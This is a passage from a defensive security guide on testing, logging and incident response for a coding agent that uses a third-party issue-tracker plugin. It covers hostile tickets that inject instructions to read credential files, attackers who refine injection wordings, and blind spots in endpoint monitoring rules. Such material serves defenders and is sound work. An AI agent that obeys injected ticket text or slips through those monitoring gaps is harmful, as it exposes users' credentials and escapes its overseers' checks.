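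A task can fail in a run where the agent also attempted the extra action, so she should record both.

Claude Code's event log helps distinguish a call rejected by a deny rule from a command blocked by the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which describes versions up to at least 2.1.269, the harness logs a `tool_decision` event when it accepts or rejects a call, and a `tool_result` event only after a tool has run. A call rejected by a deny rule therefore has no `tool_result`. A command blocked by the sandbox has both events, because the permission rules accept it and it then runs, though it usually fails.

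If she has turned on detailed logging, the record of a rejected shell command can include the command itself. The documentation doesn't list similar detail for the built-in file tools, so she may have to look up the path of a rejected read in the session transcript, using the identifier that appears in both records.

### What a clean series of runs allows

If the agent completes the unwanted action with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of no completions in *n* runs is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean series only 5% of the time:

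*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs with no completion | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 20 runs or more, 3 divided by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. One completion in 60 runs would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%, but the developer should find out why it happened before calculating anything.

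She restores the virtual machine to its original state and starts a new session before each run to keep the runs independent. Even so, 60 runs with one ticket bound the rate only for that ticket. Six runs with each of ten tickets cover more situations, but runs that share a ticket are likely to have similar results, so these 60 runs provide less certainty than 60 unrelated ones.

The calculation should also count only the runs that tested the controls. If the model ignored 48 of 60 tickets and the controls blocked its attempts on the other 12, only those 12 count. If they were a random sample, the controls' true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. But a sandbox doesn't fail at random, so repeating one command adds little. She would learn more by trying 12 different ways to reach the file, such as the file tool, a shell command, a script and a project test.

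### Attackers who adapt, and when to repeat the tests

An attacker can install the same agent as the developer, try wordings in private until one works, and then send that one every time. If only one of 1,000 possible wordings works against the agent, a developer who tries 60 of them at random has about a 94% chance of missing it. The confidence limit covers the developer's own tickets and would be far too low for the attacker's. This is another reason to give more weight to blocked attempts, since better wording doesn't give the attacker any access that the sandbox denies.

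A change in any part of the setup can make the old results invalid.

- After a change of model, she repeats the ticket runs, because "ignored" was a result about the old model.
- After an update to the agent, she repeats everything. Before Claude Code 2.1.285, for example, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if the user had turned them off in her own settings. The same settings file gave different protection on either side of that update.
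- After an update to the plugin, she runs the new version in the virtual machine and checks what it opens and contacts.
- After a change of policy, such as a new permitted address, she repeats the direct requests and the test of the plugin's process.

A remote server can change without any visible update, so it needs tests on a regular schedule.

### What to log

Claude Code can send its events to a log collector, but this is off by default. Even then, the events leave out most of what an investigator needs. A third-party plugin appears only as "third-party" and a call to its tool as "mcp_tool", so an investigator couldn't tell the issue tracker from a messaging plugin. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the names, shell commands and arguments, which can contain secrets, so the company has to protect the log too. The log should be on another machine, because a malicious server runs under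 the developer's account and could alter a log stored locally.

Each decision is also recorded with its source, which can be a setting, a hook, or the user's answer to a prompt. The issue-tracker plugin has no hooks. If none have been installed from elsewhere, an approval attributed to a hook would mean that one has since been added.

These events cover only the harness. If the tracker's server opens the credential file itself, the harness has no tool call to record. The company therefore also needs endpoint monitoring, software that records processes, file access and network connections on a computer. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security company Elastic matches the two kinds of record by time and machine, so an investigator can compare what the agent decided to run with what then happened.

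In an injection, the agent runs a command because of text in a tool result, so Niemi's claim that the user's preceding prompt explains the command doesn't apply. The investigator has to search the transcript and the validator's log for the last outside text that the agent received before the strange request.

He also suggests ordering a session's events by their sequence number. Anthropic warns that this number can restart or repeat when a user resumes a session, and recommends sorting by time first.

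| Signal | Worth investigating | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their origin | A request for a file outside the project, soon after a ticket lookup | The user mentioned that file in her prompt |
| Parent and child processes | The tracker's server starts a shell | A test runner starts dozens of processes |
| Executable paths | A program called `git` runs from the project folder | The project keeps its own copy of Python |
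| Changes to settings and startup files | The tracker's server edits the agent's settings | The user chose "don't ask again", which saves a new rule |
| Reads of credentials | The tracker's server opens the cloud credential file | The SSH client reads the key when she pushes code |
| New network destinations | The tracker's server contacts any address except the tracker's | A build downloads a new dependency |

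### False alarms from ordinary development

Coding agents do many things that would look suspicious in other software. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to watch for agents that start Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside the project folder, and for interpreters that load scripts or startup variables from a repository. But agents also do these things routinely in legitimate work. If 50 developers' agents each run tests 40 times a day with a copy of Python in the project, a rule that checks only the program's path will produce 2,000 alerts a day.

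Datadog's approach combines several facts about an event: the chain of parent processes, the full path of the program, the working folder, the environment and the timing. For example, it is normal for Python to run from the project folder halfway through a session, but much more suspicious for a program called `git` to run from that folder before the user has typed anything.

Elastic's ready-made detection rules show how much local adjustment monitoring takes. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, which looks for AI tools opening credentials and browser data, has to exclude one of Claude's own files on Windows. *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* reacts when a program changes an agent's settings for the first time in a set period, so a legitimate new tool also triggers it. The analyst then checks the change for unfamiliar server addresses or permissions, and checks whether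 the agent contacted unknown sites afterwards. When *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* flags an agent that started with its permission prompts off, the analyst has to find out whether the session was a planned run on an isolated machine or a developer's everyday work.

Monitoring can miss activity as well as raise false alarms. Elastic notes in the September 2026 version of its rule on sensitive files that, on Linux, it receives events only when a program creates a file, not when a program reads one, so a server that copied an existing SSH key on a Linux laptop would not trigger the rule. A test with the dummy credential would reveal this gap. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule covers only macOS. Monitoring child processes also misses mods, because Claude Code runs these functions inside its own process, and a file opened by a mod appears to have been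 opened by Claude Code.

### Responding to a compromise

When the evidence suggests that a plugin's code or a hostile ticket has done something harmful, the response normally follows this order.

1. Isolate the machine. Disconnect it from every network but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence that a shutdown would erase.
2. Preserve the logs. Copy the session transcripts, the agent's settings, the plugin's folder and the list of running processes to a separate drive. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and some malware removes its own traces sooner.
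3. Disable the plugin everywhere. Claude Code logs each enabled plugin at the start of a session, so a company can see which machines loaded it. If the attack also changed a project's files, anyone who opened the project may be affected, including a security engineer who downloaded it to investigate.
4. Revoke credentials from a clean machine. This covers everything the process could have read, not only the files it is known to have opened. A new token doesn't help if the old one still works.
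5. Look for persistence. The places to check include session-start hooks, editor tasks, shell startup files and background services. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports that one attack toolkit added itself to 13 AI coding tools, so the search has to include agents that the developer rarely uses.
6. Review commits and published packages. The reviewer looks for anything that went out under the developer's name after the compromise began, and compares whole packages, including their install scripts.
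7. Rebuild the machine. A list of known malicious files may be incomplete, so deleting those files doesn't show that the machine is clean.
8. Notify the people affected, including the employer, the plugin's maintainers, the marketplace and anyone who installed a package from step 6. If customers' data was within reach, the company may also have a legal duty to report it.

Some malware makes step 4 dangerous. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes an attack from August 2026 on keyv and cacheable, two widely used groups of JavaScript packages. The malware stole a GitHub token and installed a background program that tested the token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token because it had been revoked, the program ran whatever command the attacker had supplied. Marinho says nobody can know in advance what the command would do. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*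 reports a similar attack in which the command deleted the user's home folder. Infinum, a software company, began its response by stopping its staff from doing anything.

Marinho recommends removing the malware before revoking any credential, which reverses steps 4 and 5 but lets the attacker keep using the stolen credentials in the meantime. Revoking first should not set off this kind of trap if every machine that might be infected is offline and stays offline until someone has rebuilt it, because a disconnected machine never receives GitHub's rejection. If the company isn't sure that it has found every such machine, Marinho's order is safer. In either case, the token for publishing packages should be the first credential revoked, since the malware used stolen publishing tokens to spread to other packages.

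Good logs also let outsiders check a company's conclusions about an attack. After an attack through the TanStack JavaScript packages in May 2026, the software company Grafana Labs found that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company then gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit.

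### What the plugin's maintainer has to do

A maintainer has to protect users whose machines she can't inspect. Red Hat advises maintainers to write a response plan before they need it and publish it in the repository with a private contact for security reports. The plan has six parts: contain the attack, work out which releases it affects, withdraw them, notify users, fix the cause and replace credentials, and publish an account of what happened.

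Finding the cause matters because replacing credentials may not remove it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the TanStack attackers used permissions the project's automatic build process already had, rather than stolen tokens for publishing packages. New tokens would have left that process just as open to attack. Proof of origin doesn't show that a release is safe either. The malicious keyv release carried a valid certificate of how it was built, because the project's normal build process had built it from source that already contained the malware.

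Withdrawing a release stops new installations but doesn't remove copies that people already have, and users who pinned a malicious version will keep it until they change the pin. Withdrawal can also be slow. According to devtake, a technology blog that summarised TanStack's own account, the package registry's rules prevented immediate removal because other packages depended on the affected versions, which stayed available for hours. The notice therefore has to list the exact versions and commit hashes, when they were available, what the code could read and which version is safe.

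Outsiders noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes. Devtake says the project had no internal alerts and learned of the attack from them. A smaller plugin may not have anyone watching so closely, but its maintainer can at least set up an alert for every new release, so that she notices any she didn't make.

After the fix, she can write automatic tests to check that the plugin behaves as described. Red Hat gives the example of a plugin that is supposed to make no network connections. Its tests should fail if it makes one. For the issue tracker, the test would fail if the server contacted any address except the tracker's.

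### A worked timeline

In this invented incident, an attacker takes over the account that publishes the issue tracker's server package and releases a malicious version at 09:40. The developer's laptop is safe because she pinned the reviewed version. But a colleague installed the plugin without a sandbox and kept its original startup command, which downloads the newest package. His Mac laptop has endpoint monitoring that records file reads.

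| Time | Log entry | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Agent log: a plugin's MCP server connects | None, since this happens in every session |
| 10:02:12 | Endpoint log: the server's process opens the cloud credential file. The agent log has no tool call at that time | Treat this as malicious code in the server, not a hostile ticket |
| 10:02:13 | Network log: the same process contacts an address that no one in the company has used before | Raise an alert, because the two events together have no ordinary explanation |
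| 10:06 | The alert reaches a security engineer | Disconnect the laptop and leave it on |
| 10:15 | File hashes: the server package differs from the one the developer reviewed | Keep a copy as evidence and warn the maintainers |
| 10:25 | Agent logs: four laptops loaded the plugin today. Endpoint logs: one other laptop ran the new package | Disable the plugin on all four and disconnect the second laptop |
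| 10:35 | Process lists: neither disconnected laptop has a program that tests tokens | Revoke both users' credentials from a clean machine, and keep the laptops offline |
| 10:50 | Cloud provider's log: someone used the colleague's key at 10:09 from an unknown address to list stored files | Find out what those files contain and who has to be told |
| 11:10 | Endpoint log: at 10:02:15, the server added a session-start hook to the colleague's settings | Rebuild the laptop, and check the other one for the same change |
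| 11:40 | Code host's and package registry's logs: no activity from either account since 09:40 | No need to withdraw any code or packages |
| 12:15 | The full record above | Notify the marketplace and any customers whose files were in the cloud account |

Checking the plugin's version number at 10:25 would not have helped, because it was the same on all four laptops. The malicious code was in a separate package that the startup command downloaded, and only the endpoint logs recorded which package had run.

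A hostile ticket on the developer's own laptop would leave a different record. The agent log would show a ticket lookup followed by a rejected request for the credential file, both linked to the same user prompt, with no result after the rejection. The endpoint log would show no process opening the file. The developer would end the session, report the ticket and review everything else the agent did after the lookup, especially its edits to the project. If those actions were harmless, she would have no reason to revoke her cloud key or rebuild the laptop.
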